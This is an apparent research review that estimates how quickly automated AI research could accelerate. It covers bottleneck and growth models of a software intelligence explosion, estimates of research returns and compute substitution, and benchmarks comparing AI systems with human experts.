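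The comparison may not be symmetrical. A week is barely enough time to start a project, which puts SlowCorp at a disadvantage that has no matching advantage for a company given extra decades. One commenter argued that progress is limited by the number of experiments at nearly the scale of the best models, and doubted that any amount of work on models the size of GPT-2 could have led to today's reasoning models. The reply was that a lab could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments close to that size. The thought experiment is a good test of whether someone's intuitions are consistent, but the factor of 20 remains a guess.

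There might also be a ceiling on useful intelligence. Computers are vastly better than people at multiplication. They nearly always beat people at chess too, but after vast amounts of analysis they mostly choose openings that people have used for decades. Newman wondered whether the possible advantage shrinks as problems become more open-ended, because the number of options grows too fast for extra intelligence to help much. He thought it was too soon to tell. Part of his evidence was that AI could not yet handle large software projects, and that evidence is weaker now because coding agents have improved a great deal.

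### A factor of three or a factor of a thousand

Newman did not know whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at developing AI. He thought it depended on why human researchers are slow. If progress comes from a long series of small successes, each providing information needed for the next, even a genius has to do most of the routine work, and the factor would be nearer three. But if people keep missing breakthroughs they could have found in data they already have, a team of brilliant AIs could skip much of the work, and the factor could be nearer a thousand.

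Physics offers an example of each. Experiments had already produced enough evidence for special relativity that someone else would probably have found it soon without Einstein. But nobody needed general relativity to explain the observations of the time, and physicists tend to think it might have taken much longer without him. Darwin's theory is similar, since the evidence for natural selection is everywhere and people had overlooked it for centuries.

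These examples show that large missed opportunities exist, but not how common they are, because we remember the people who found them. AI research also depends more on trial and error than general relativity did. If experiments take up half the time, doing everything else instantly only doubles the speed of research. A thousandfold speedup would then also require each experiment to yield 500 times as much progress.

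### Jones's model of research

The economist Benjamin Jones built a more general model of such bottlenecks in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He examined how much being smarter helps with a task and what holds progress back once intelligence is plentiful, questions that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had raised under the term "marginal returns to intelligence."

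In the model, a lab has a fixed budget and a range of research tasks. People can do all of the tasks and machines can do some of them, and the lab uses a machine wherever it gets more done per dollar. Progress depends on a kind of average of r, the output of each task:

rate of progress ∝ [average of r^θ]^(1/θ)

The number θ measures how easily success at one task makes up for failure at another. When θ is 1, the total is the ordinary average, and success at a single task can raise it without limit. When θ is −1, the total is the harmonic average, in which the weakest tasks matter most. Jones pointed out in a talk on the San Francisco Fed's *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026) page that the harmonic average of one and infinity is only two, so a bottleneck at one task limits the gain from even infinite ability at another.

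Amdahl's law also uses a harmonic average. Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor had earlier estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found it was negative in every field, with a median of about −1. Their estimates come from comparing teams of people, so they may not hold for combinations of people and AI.

With θ at −1 and AI that is infinitely good at its tasks, the result is simple. Let m be the share of the budget that already goes to machines and other non-labour costs, and h the share of today's human tasks that people still do. Then

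maximum speed-up = 1 / [h × (1 − m)]²

Jones sets m at one third, roughly the figure for research in the United States. If AI takes over no human tasks but existing machines become infinitely good, a third of the budget is no longer needed for those tasks. By Amdahl's law, this alone makes research 1.5 times faster. The lab can then spend the freed money on the remaining tasks, which gives another factor of 1.5, and 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The limit rises quickly as AI takes over more of the human work:

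| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

A tenfold speed-up therefore requires AI to take over slightly more than half of what human researchers do, however capable it is. In this model, even Amodei's imagined "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would speed up research less than tenfold if people outside the data centre still had to do most of the tasks they do now. On the same assumptions, Newman's factor of three requires AI to take over about 13 percent of human tasks, and his factor of a thousand about 95 percent.

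Those limits apply to infinitely good AI, but AI in the intermediate stage is only somewhat better than people. Suppose machines now do half of all research tasks and AI takes over the rest, but gets no more done per dollar than machines do now. Research then goes 2.25 times as fast. If the machines also become twice as productive, it goes 4.5 times as fast. So full automation by modestly superhuman AI could have a modest effect at first, unless the AI is also very cheap or very fast. These figures cover only the immediate effect, before faster research produces better AI.

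Jones supports his view with past cases in which machines became vastly better than people at an important task. Software now runs in seconds a statistical analysis that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics does not seem to have advanced ten times faster as a result. He expects the gains to vary widely between fields: they could be enormous in pure mathematics and software design but much smaller in drug development.

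AI research is hard to place between these extremes. Nearly all of it happens on computers, so a high level of automation is plausible, but its experiments need expensive hardware. If AI improves only half of the non-labour tasks and takes over no human ones, the limit falls from 2.25 to 1.44. But *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argues that thinking can replace computing power more easily in AI research than economists' estimates for other fields suggest. If so, a shortage of computing power might not slow an intelligence explosion until its late stages.

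### A test in software development

Programmers already have AI that makes one part of their work much faster, so we can check the bottleneck argument against their output. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer who had been active a year earlier.

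Developers who used every generation of coding tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made up to 180 percent more commits (saved sets of code changes). But they worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases (finished versions for users).

The gain shrinks at almost every stage between writing code and releasing it. The table gives the increase from autocomplete alone and the separate effect of agents that work alongside the developer. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for review.

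| Measure of output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues fitted a model to the autocomplete figures and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort needed at the next. A lower elasticity means that one is harder to replace with the other. The harmonic average in Jones's typical field corresponds to 0.5, so the bottlenecks here look even tighter. Demirer and colleagues' estimates imply that an unlimited supply of free code would raise output at the next stage by only about 59 percent if human effort there stayed the same.

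The study was not a randomised experiment, and people may adopt a new tool just when they are about to work harder. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at two coding tools that do not use AI. One had no lasting effect on commits, and the other raised them by about 23 percent, far less than the AI agents did. The study also provides little evidence about quality. The number of new iPhone apps per month rose from 30,000–50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps did not grow. The new apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them.

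This is good evidence that a large gain at one task can produce a small gain overall while people still do the tasks around it. It is much weaker evidence about AI that could do the whole job. Newer agents have already increased pull requests much more than the model fitted to autocomplete predicted, apparently because they also help directly with that later stage. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code written and software released to narrow if AI takes over more of the stages that still need people.

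## Growth models: how long the stage could last

Jones's limits apply to a single step, in which a lab adopts AI and its research goes faster by some factor. But faster research produces better AI, which then does the next round of research. Growth models follow this loop over time, so they can be used to roughly estimate how long the intermediate stage could last.

Much of the debate starts from the model in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025). The model begins when AI can do every task in AI research, which is roughly where Newman's stage begins for that kind of work. It then holds the lab's hardware fixed to show what software could do alone, though real labs would keep buying chips. Software here means everything else that makes AI better, including algorithms, training methods, data and the tools that turn a model into an agent.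 A lab can use better software almost at once, while new chips and data centres take years.

### The feedback loop

Eth and Davidson explain the loop with a toy example. One AI writes one research paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers, which two AIs write in three months, and the one after that takes 18, which four AIs write in four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress fizzles out.

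If the doublings instead take 2 papers, then 3, then 4.5, the AIs finish them in 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, so progress accelerates. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

The number r measures this. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, meaning all the research ever done in the field. If S is software efficiency and X is cumulative research input, then

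S ∝ X^r

To double S, researchers must multiply X by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. But the lab now has twice as many AI researchers, because each needs half the computing power, so the work takes half as long as it otherwise would:

time for a doubling ÷ time for the one before = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. Doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below.

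Suppose the first doubling takes three months. At r = 2, the first five doublings take 3, 2.1, 1.5, 1.1 and 0.75 months, so software becomes 32 times as efficient in about 8 months. At r = 0.7, they take 3, 4, 5.4, 7.3 and 9.8 months, or about 30 months in all. The gap widens as the doublings continue:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Five doublings (32 times) | Ten doublings (about 1,000 times) |
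|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 8 years | over 250 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 30 months | 13 years |
| 1 | The same | 15 months | 30 months |
| 1.4 | 0.82 times | 10 months | 14 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 8 months | 10 months |

Nobody knows how many doublings separate modestly superhuman AI from vastly superhuman AI. This number has little effect on how long the stage lasts if r is well above 1. At r = 2, for example, the second five doublings take only about six weeks, so people have nearly all their time to react at the beginning. If r is below 1, the length of the stage depends heavily on the number of doublings, and software progress alone may never get AI to the end of it.

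At r = 2 the formula also gives infinitely many doublings in a little over ten months. That is impossible, so r must fall as software approaches physical limits. Those limits may be far off. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that efficiency could still improve by a factor of a million to ten thousand trillion after AI takes over the research. That is 20 to 53 doublings, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace.

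The length of the first doubling also matters. Eth and Davidson estimated that efficiency was doubling about every six months under human researchers. They thought an automated lab with the equivalent of millions of top researchers might cut this to a month or two. A first doubling of one month would divide every figure in the table by three. Even at r = 0.7, software would then improve about 30-fold within a year, which they put in the same range as today's pace of AI progress, including hardware growth. AI could therefore get through much of the intermediate stage before progress noticeably slowed.

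The workforce might start much smaller, though. If the first capable systems need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million of them would do only as much work as a few thousand experts.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson used a median improvement of 28 percent a year on problems with large datasets. They measured research effort by the growth in US programming jobs and computer science degrees, which was about 7 percent a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4, though they warned that this figure is especially unreliable.

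Epoch AI used a more careful version of the method, with statistical models and, for computer vision, a count of the people who had published papers in the field. Eth and Davidson collected its central estimates:

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |

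Of the fields measured, only computer vision and reinforcement learning rely on deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI, and the estimates for computer vision ranged from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson then adjusted the estimates by judgement. They thought the figures might need to double to account for improvements made after a model's main training, and perhaps double again for new capabilities that efficiency measures don't capture. This gave them a best guess of 1 to 4, which they cut to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical data come from a time when hardware was growing quickly. Because that range includes values above and below 1, they put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at only 30 to 60 percent if hardware stayed fixed and society did not intervene.

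*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) added an estimate for language models, the most relevant case. The estimate's 90 percent interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21, whereas the intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning extend well below 1.

Even so, Ho and Whitfill did not trust these numbers much. Counting papers on language misses ideas borrowed from elsewhere, such as the "residual connections" in modern language models, which drew heavily on work in computer vision. They also had only an average rate of software progress, not a year-by-year record. As a check, they used OpenAI's own growth from 2022 to 2025. In continuous annual rates, its computing power grew by about 1.3, its staff by 0.85 and the efficiency of language-model training by 1.1. If computing power makes up two thirds of research effort, then

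r ≈ 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This method puts r almost exactly on the threshold. It has the opposite flaw from counting papers, because it leaves out the academic research that OpenAI drew on. Academic inputs probably grew more slowly, so including them would raise r.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues used the estimates from paper counts to project how quickly AI progress could accelerate. The central values of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. They calculated that if r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, but also Eth and Davidson, so the review is not an independent check on the model.

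The timetable depends on an oddly high value of λ, the gain from having more researchers at one time. Chan and colleagues set r = λ/β, where β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. They use an average λ of 1.4, which means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. One would expect less than twice as fast, since researchers duplicate work and get in each other's way. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping r the same lengthens the timetable from a year and a half to about two years, which is still fast. Their calculation is cautious in another respect, because it starts from today's doubling time, with no initial jump from the larger workforce.

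The model may also fail at the speeds of progress considered here. Economists built it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill point out that it puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it implies that an infinite number of them would make infinite progress in five minutes. In reality, researchers can't do all the work at once, because some discoveries have to come before others.

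Most versions also treat an increase in AI ability as an increase in the number of AIs. When better software lets a lab run twice as many copies, the workforce doubles, but the effect of making each copy smarter is much less clear. Many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius, in which case gains in ability would speed up research more than the model predicts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separately models how better technology lets the same chips do more research and how it shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do.

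### Whether hardware holds the loop back

The main objection to a fast loop is that AI workers cannot replace the hardware that experiments need. Ho and Whitfill illustrate the possible effect by supposing that labs spend two thirds of their research budgets on computing power and one third on people, and that these shares reflect what each contributes. If AI then multiplies the labour but not the hardware, only a third of the research effort benefits. The effective value of r falls by a factor of three, from estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6. At r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

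That calculation still assumes that extra labour can help without limit. Whether it can depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and hardware, σ, the same measure that Demirer and colleagues estimated for programmers. A farmer can dig a ditch with one excavator or with twenty people, so σ is high. A taxi firm with ten cars gains almost nothing from an eleventh driver on the same shift, so σ is close to zero.

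If σ is below 1, research on fixed hardware has a top speed, however many AIs do it and however clever they are. In a standard economic model that gives labour and hardware equal weight, the top speed is

maximum speed-up = 2^(σ/(1 − σ))

| σ | Maximum research speed-up on fixed hardware |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

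Economists' estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in other industries range from about 0.45 to 0.87. An elasticity of 0.7, the figure for American manufacturing, would limit the speed-up to about five or six times, even before ideas got harder to find.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ for AI research itself, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper over this period while researchers' pay rose. If labs can easily replace people with chips, they should have responded by buying far more computing power per employee.

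By this measure they did. When wages rose by 1 percent relative to the price of computing, computing power per employee rose by about 2.6 percent, so σ was about 2.6 and a shortage of hardware would not stop an explosion. But Whitfill and Wu tried a second model, in which a lab learns only from experiments close to the size of its largest AI models. As those AI models grow, each useful experiment needs more computing power. In this version σ was about zero, and extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

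The conditions for an explosion therefore depend on the model. In the first, r need only exceed 1. In the second, software must become so much easier to improve as it gets better that even a fixed human staff could set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

The data are too limited to choose between the models. There are only 27 yearly observations, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every lab's research computing was always a third of its training computing. If that ratio changed much, the second result could be badly wrong. The first result is also fragile, because calculating the price of computing another way lowers σ from 2.6 to 0.89, just below the threshold.

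Davidson had already replied to the hardware objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* He argued that estimates from other industries are weak evidence about AI research because they come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Over longer periods, estimates of σ tend to rise towards 1 as firms reorganise to use whatever is abundant, and fast-thinking AIs might reorganise a lab in days or weeks.

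He also argued that research depends on the number of experiments a lab can run, rather than on how much hardware it has. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. If labour and experiments both double with each doubling of software, the loop again depends only on whether r exceeds 1, however low σ is. This argument doesn't hold if experiments must keep growing with the largest models to be useful. But Davidson noted that for a decade training runs had grown faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. He saw no sign that algorithms were improving more slowly as a result.

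That is good evidence against a σ of zero, but weaker evidence about what happens when hardware is fixed, because total computing power rose enormously over the same decade. Small experiments can also replace some large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But some algorithms can't be tested at small scale.

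A commenter on Davidson's post objected to the economic model itself, using the example of a lab with today's chips but only one researcher, who thinks ten times more slowly than normal. With a low σ, the model predicts that adding billions of superintelligent colleagues would make this lab at most about four times faster, yet real labs are already far faster than that. The same formula predicts that modern chips would barely help a lab whose only computer was a man with an abacus. The top speed therefore depends on how scarce each input is today, and nobody has measured that well.

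Davidson concluded that σ was probably between 0.83 and 1, so hardware might not slow the loop much until AI labour had grown about 100,000-fold. He gave a 10 to 40 percent chance that AI's effective training compute would grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Ho and Whitfill think experiments are now the most promising way to narrow such ranges, though they doubt experiments alone will settle the question. One such experiment would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they discover.

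### Training time and temporary spurts

Each new generation of AI may need its own training run, which can take three months or more for a leading model. If every run took that long, progress could not come in ever shorter steps. But a lab could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next run. Suppose the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90 percent as long as the one before. Any number of runs would then fit into 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 20 months. If each run takes 75 percent as long, the limit is 8 months. Davidson estimated that retraining would make the period between full automation and superhuman AI one to three times as long, which would delay an explosion but probably not prevent one.

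Acceleration can also stop partway. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) describes a growth spurt that ends once AI has improved the parts of the work it is good at. Suppose a system runs two processes that each use half its computing power, and AI cuts what one of them needs to almost nothing. As in Amdahl's law, the whole system becomes only about twice as efficient until someone improves the other process. Some gains also have a fixed limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can get at most twice as fast.

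The loop might also improve AI mainly at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and algorithm tuning. Progress on open-ended work could then stay slow, because it depends on data or judgement that the loop does not supply.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues also look at the period before full automation. They ask how much a better model must help its developers for progress to keep accelerating without more people or hardware. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

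return to research × extra research effort per point of ability × points of ability gained from better algorithms > 1

They set the first at 1 because algorithms and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at 6.5 from past models. The second must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so that upgrade alone would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

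The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive after a rise of 16 points, or 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even that is very likely too high, though they expect the figure to rise as models improve.

The gap between 9 and 15 percent depends on uncertain estimates. One of the newer estimates cited has algorithms improving tenfold a year, not threefold. Changing only that figure lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, which would mean the loop already sustains itself. On the other hand, labs have recently been putting much more AI labour into research, so each unit of effort has achieved less and the threshold should be higher. The calculation gives companies a useful number to track, but it can't yet show whether they are above or below the threshold.

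### Whether the outside world sets a speed limit

All these models describe progress inside a lab. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published by the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Narayanan debated how much of AI progress happens there. Narayanan thinks AI must learn many jobs by doing them in real organisations, where it meets failures that nobody can simulate. A travel-booking agent has to book real trips, and customers may not want to pay for its mistakes. On this view, developers have to wait for both the data and the customers, however fast their research goes.

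Cotra asked what would happen if AI could learn from games, code and work inside its own company, then apply those skills to messier tasks elsewhere. Narayanan agreed that this would be strong evidence against his view. He said the same of a dependable shopping or wedding-planning agent, even one too slow and expensive to sell, because he expected costs to fall quickly. He had seen no sign that extra computing power alone could make agents that reliable.

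Narayanan and Cotra were partly measuring different things. Narayanan expects AI to affect the wider economy gradually over decades, as people adopt it and jobs shift towards what it cannot do. Cotra's concern doesn't depend on every job changing. She worries that companies will use AI almost entirely to build better AI, so that the outside world sees little until a very capable system emerges after "a short few years". Hospitals may adopt AI slowly, but that doesn't slow a lab, or a criminal who ignores the rules.

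Cotra's point is stronger for AI research during the intermediate stage, because a lab can test a new algorithm on its own computers without waiting for customers. Narayanan's limit applies better to Newman's broader definition, which covers almost all economically meaningful tasks. The limit would also affect the lab if better AI research turned out to need skills that models can learn only outside it. Narayanan said he would change his mind substantially if AI companies began letting AI lead teams, decide on purchases and move large sums of money. He supported Cotra's call for companies to disclose such changes.

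### Which assumptions make the stage short or long

For the stage to last only months, AI must do essentially all of the research, r must stay well above 1 on fixed hardware, and experiments that are small or use less compute must be good enough. If the first doubling took one month and r were 1.4, ten doublings would take about five months, or up to fifteen months including time for retraining.

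Under less extreme assumptions, the stage would last a few years. If r is 1 and the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take two and a half years. If hardware is a severe constraint and r is nearer 0.5, software progress soon becomes very slow, and further progress depends mainly on new chips. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At that rate, hardware alone would provide ten doublings in about six years.

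The stage could last decades only if hardware growth slowed too, or if the end of the stage depended on skills that AI can learn only from slow experience in the outside world. Hardware growth might slow because electricity or money ran short or the public opposed new data centres. Narayanan's forecast of gradual change over decades fits the case where skills are slow to learn, but it covers the whole economy, and a lab could reach vastly superhuman AI research long before the economy caught up.

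## Tests of AI against human experts

Growth models of an intelligence explosion usually begin once AI can do essentially all of AI research, so their forecasts depend on how far current systems are from that point. The most direct way to measure this is to give AI and skilled people the same work. This is fairly easy with well-specified tasks, which software can grade, and AI now does extremely well at them. Fair tests of open-ended work are rarer and harder to grade, and AI's results on them are weaker but improving quickly.

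### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, runs the best-known comparison. It measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task the AI has a 50% chance of completing. A task's length is the working time it takes skilled humans. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one expert needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long.

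The AI makes six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

probability of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^b]

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the AI's time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. If b is 1, an AI with an eight-hour horizon completes 80 percent of two-hour tasks but about 9 percent of 80-hour tasks.

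The success rate of one half at the horizon is an average across tasks, and an AI's success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish their successful tasks several times faster.

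METR's human testers have about five years' relevant experience on average, but they start each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would often be faster, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can do an experienced employee's day of work.

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, and it has grown faster since. In January 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours.

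### Why measurement is failing at the top

METR's latest update, published on 20 November 2026, added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays reporting by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow from 40 hours to a working month in about seven and a half months and to a working year in about 20 months.

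The update's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR can locate a horizon only if its tasks include some that the AI fails. Most tasks in its original set took people eight hours or less. METR (2026) introduced a larger set in January, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) acknowledged that the best models soon succeeded at nearly all of those tasks too. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on that set are unreliable.

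Few longer tasks exist because building them requires paying experts for days or weeks of work. Cotra noted that the times listed for humans to complete them are also more often guesses. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model could be hardly better than Opus 4.5 or able to do more than a week's work.

It's also unclear what a very long horizon would mean. METR (2026) asked whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager, or do the whole job alone. It had no answer, because none of its tasks involved going back and forth with a person. The tasks were also all self-contained, while most human projects that last for months require collaboration.

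### What counts as the human score

Errors in the human times carry over to the AI's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the horizons to account for such errors. METR's average leaves out failed attempts, so if one expert finishes in three hours and three others give up, the task still counts as three hours long. Including the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical experts by about as much as individual testers differ from each other, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could really be anything from 5 to 28 hours.

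The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If every human time is 50 percent too long, so is every horizon, and the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. One exception, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test, is that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger experts. That would make those tasks look shorter than they should, so true progress would be faster than METR's trend.

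The choice of human baseline can change whether AI or humans score higher on a test. Epoch AI found this when it tried to measure human performance on FrontierMath, a set of 300 mathematics questions that range from undergraduate problems to ones that Fields Medal winners find challenging. In 2025 it invited about 40 exceptional students and specialists to a competition at MIT. They formed eight teams and had four and a half hours to answer 23 of the questions, with internet access but no AI. OpenAI's model o4-mini scored 22 percent on the same questions.

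| Human baseline | Score |
|---|---|
| Average team | 19% |
| Questions that at least one of the eight teams solved | 35% |
| Average team, adjusted to the difficulty of the full benchmark | about 30% |
| At least one team, with the same adjustment | 52% |

The model beat the average team by less than one question but fell well short of the eight teams combined. No team had specialists in all four of the advanced subjects, so the average probably understates what a well-chosen team could do. The combined score favors the human teams because they had eight attempts at each question and the model had only one.

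The adjusted scores look more relevant to the full benchmark, but the same adjustment predicts a score of 37 percent for o4-mini, about twice the 19 percent it actually got. The adjustment may inflate the human scores by a similar amount. Epoch AI still considered 30 to 50 percent the most informative baseline, and expected AI to pass it by the end of 2025. It also noted that people might have done much better with more time.

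### Research calculations and open problems

A newer physics test, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), is closer to actual research. It contains 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to cosmology. Each answer is hard to guess but easy to check. Without AI, a world expert in the problem's subject could typically solve it in about a day or less, while a physicist from a neighbouring specialty would need considerably longer.

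One problem asks for the Page time of a black string, a quantity from the study of black holes and quantum information. A published paper solves a similar problem in five dimensions. The solver has to find that paper, adapt its equations to four dimensions, and write a program that handles them near the points where they break down. One of the paper's authors took about a day to do this. Chandra and colleagues estimate that, before modern AI agents, only a few other experts could have done it, and would have needed several days.

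GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 answers right, at an average cost of less than $3 per answer. Without internet access, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 92 percent. Two problems turned out not to specify their conventions fully, so the marking allowed for the different conventions the agents chose.

TheoPhysEval has no human contestants, so it has no human score like FrontierMath's. Its comparison with humans relies on specialists' estimates of how long the work would take. But no physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems, and Chandra and colleagues conclude that some models may already surpass the best human researchers at concrete calculations.

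They do not conclude the same about physics research. Solving their problems means applying known techniques to extend known results, and a physicist usually reaches such a calculation only late in a project. Someone must first construct a theory, choose a question about it, and turn that question into a calculation. When they wrote, AI agents working alone had not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

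Famous open problems in mathematics are an unusually hard test of AI against human experts, since every specialist who tried to solve them had failed. Chandra and colleagues list the Navier–Stokes problem (a Millennium Prize problem) and the "dying percolation conjecture" among those that AI agents have solved. In some cases, the people who prompted the agents had no formal training in mathematics.

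In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. The proof comes with a version for the proof-checking software Lean. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse*. This is strong evidence against the idea that AI can only apply methods people have already found.

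The proofs do not give a success rate, because we hear much more about the problems AI solves than about the ones it fails to solve. The problems are also well specified, though extremely difficult. Mathematicians had already stated them exactly and decided they mattered, and anyone with the right software can check a formal proof.

### Freelance projects

Results on well-specified tasks may be a poor guide to performance on messier work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside the companies. At 80 percent reliability, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap could come from the estimates, since Naam converted scores on other benchmarks into METR horizons. Some real assignments may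 also have been impossible for anyone to finish. But METR also found that the agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) compares AI agents with professionals more directly. It uses real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as game development, architecture and video animation. An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Human judges compare the result with what the professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects in which they consider the AI's work at least as good.

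The best agent scored 2.5 percent on the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which gives about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The index therefore separates the leading models clearly, which many other tests no longer do.

An AI as good as the freelancers would score about 50 percent if the judges never called a tie, and higher if they did, because ties count toward the AI's score. By this rough standard, Fable 5.2 is still somewhat below the professionals but no longer far behind. The single percentage doesn't show whether it is slightly worse at everything or excellent at some kinds of project and useless at others.

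These projects are open-ended in the sense that no program can grade the result. But the client has already decided what to order, and the job ends when the work is delivered. An AI researcher, by contrast, often has to decide what is worth making, then change the plan when an experiment fails.

### Tests of AI research

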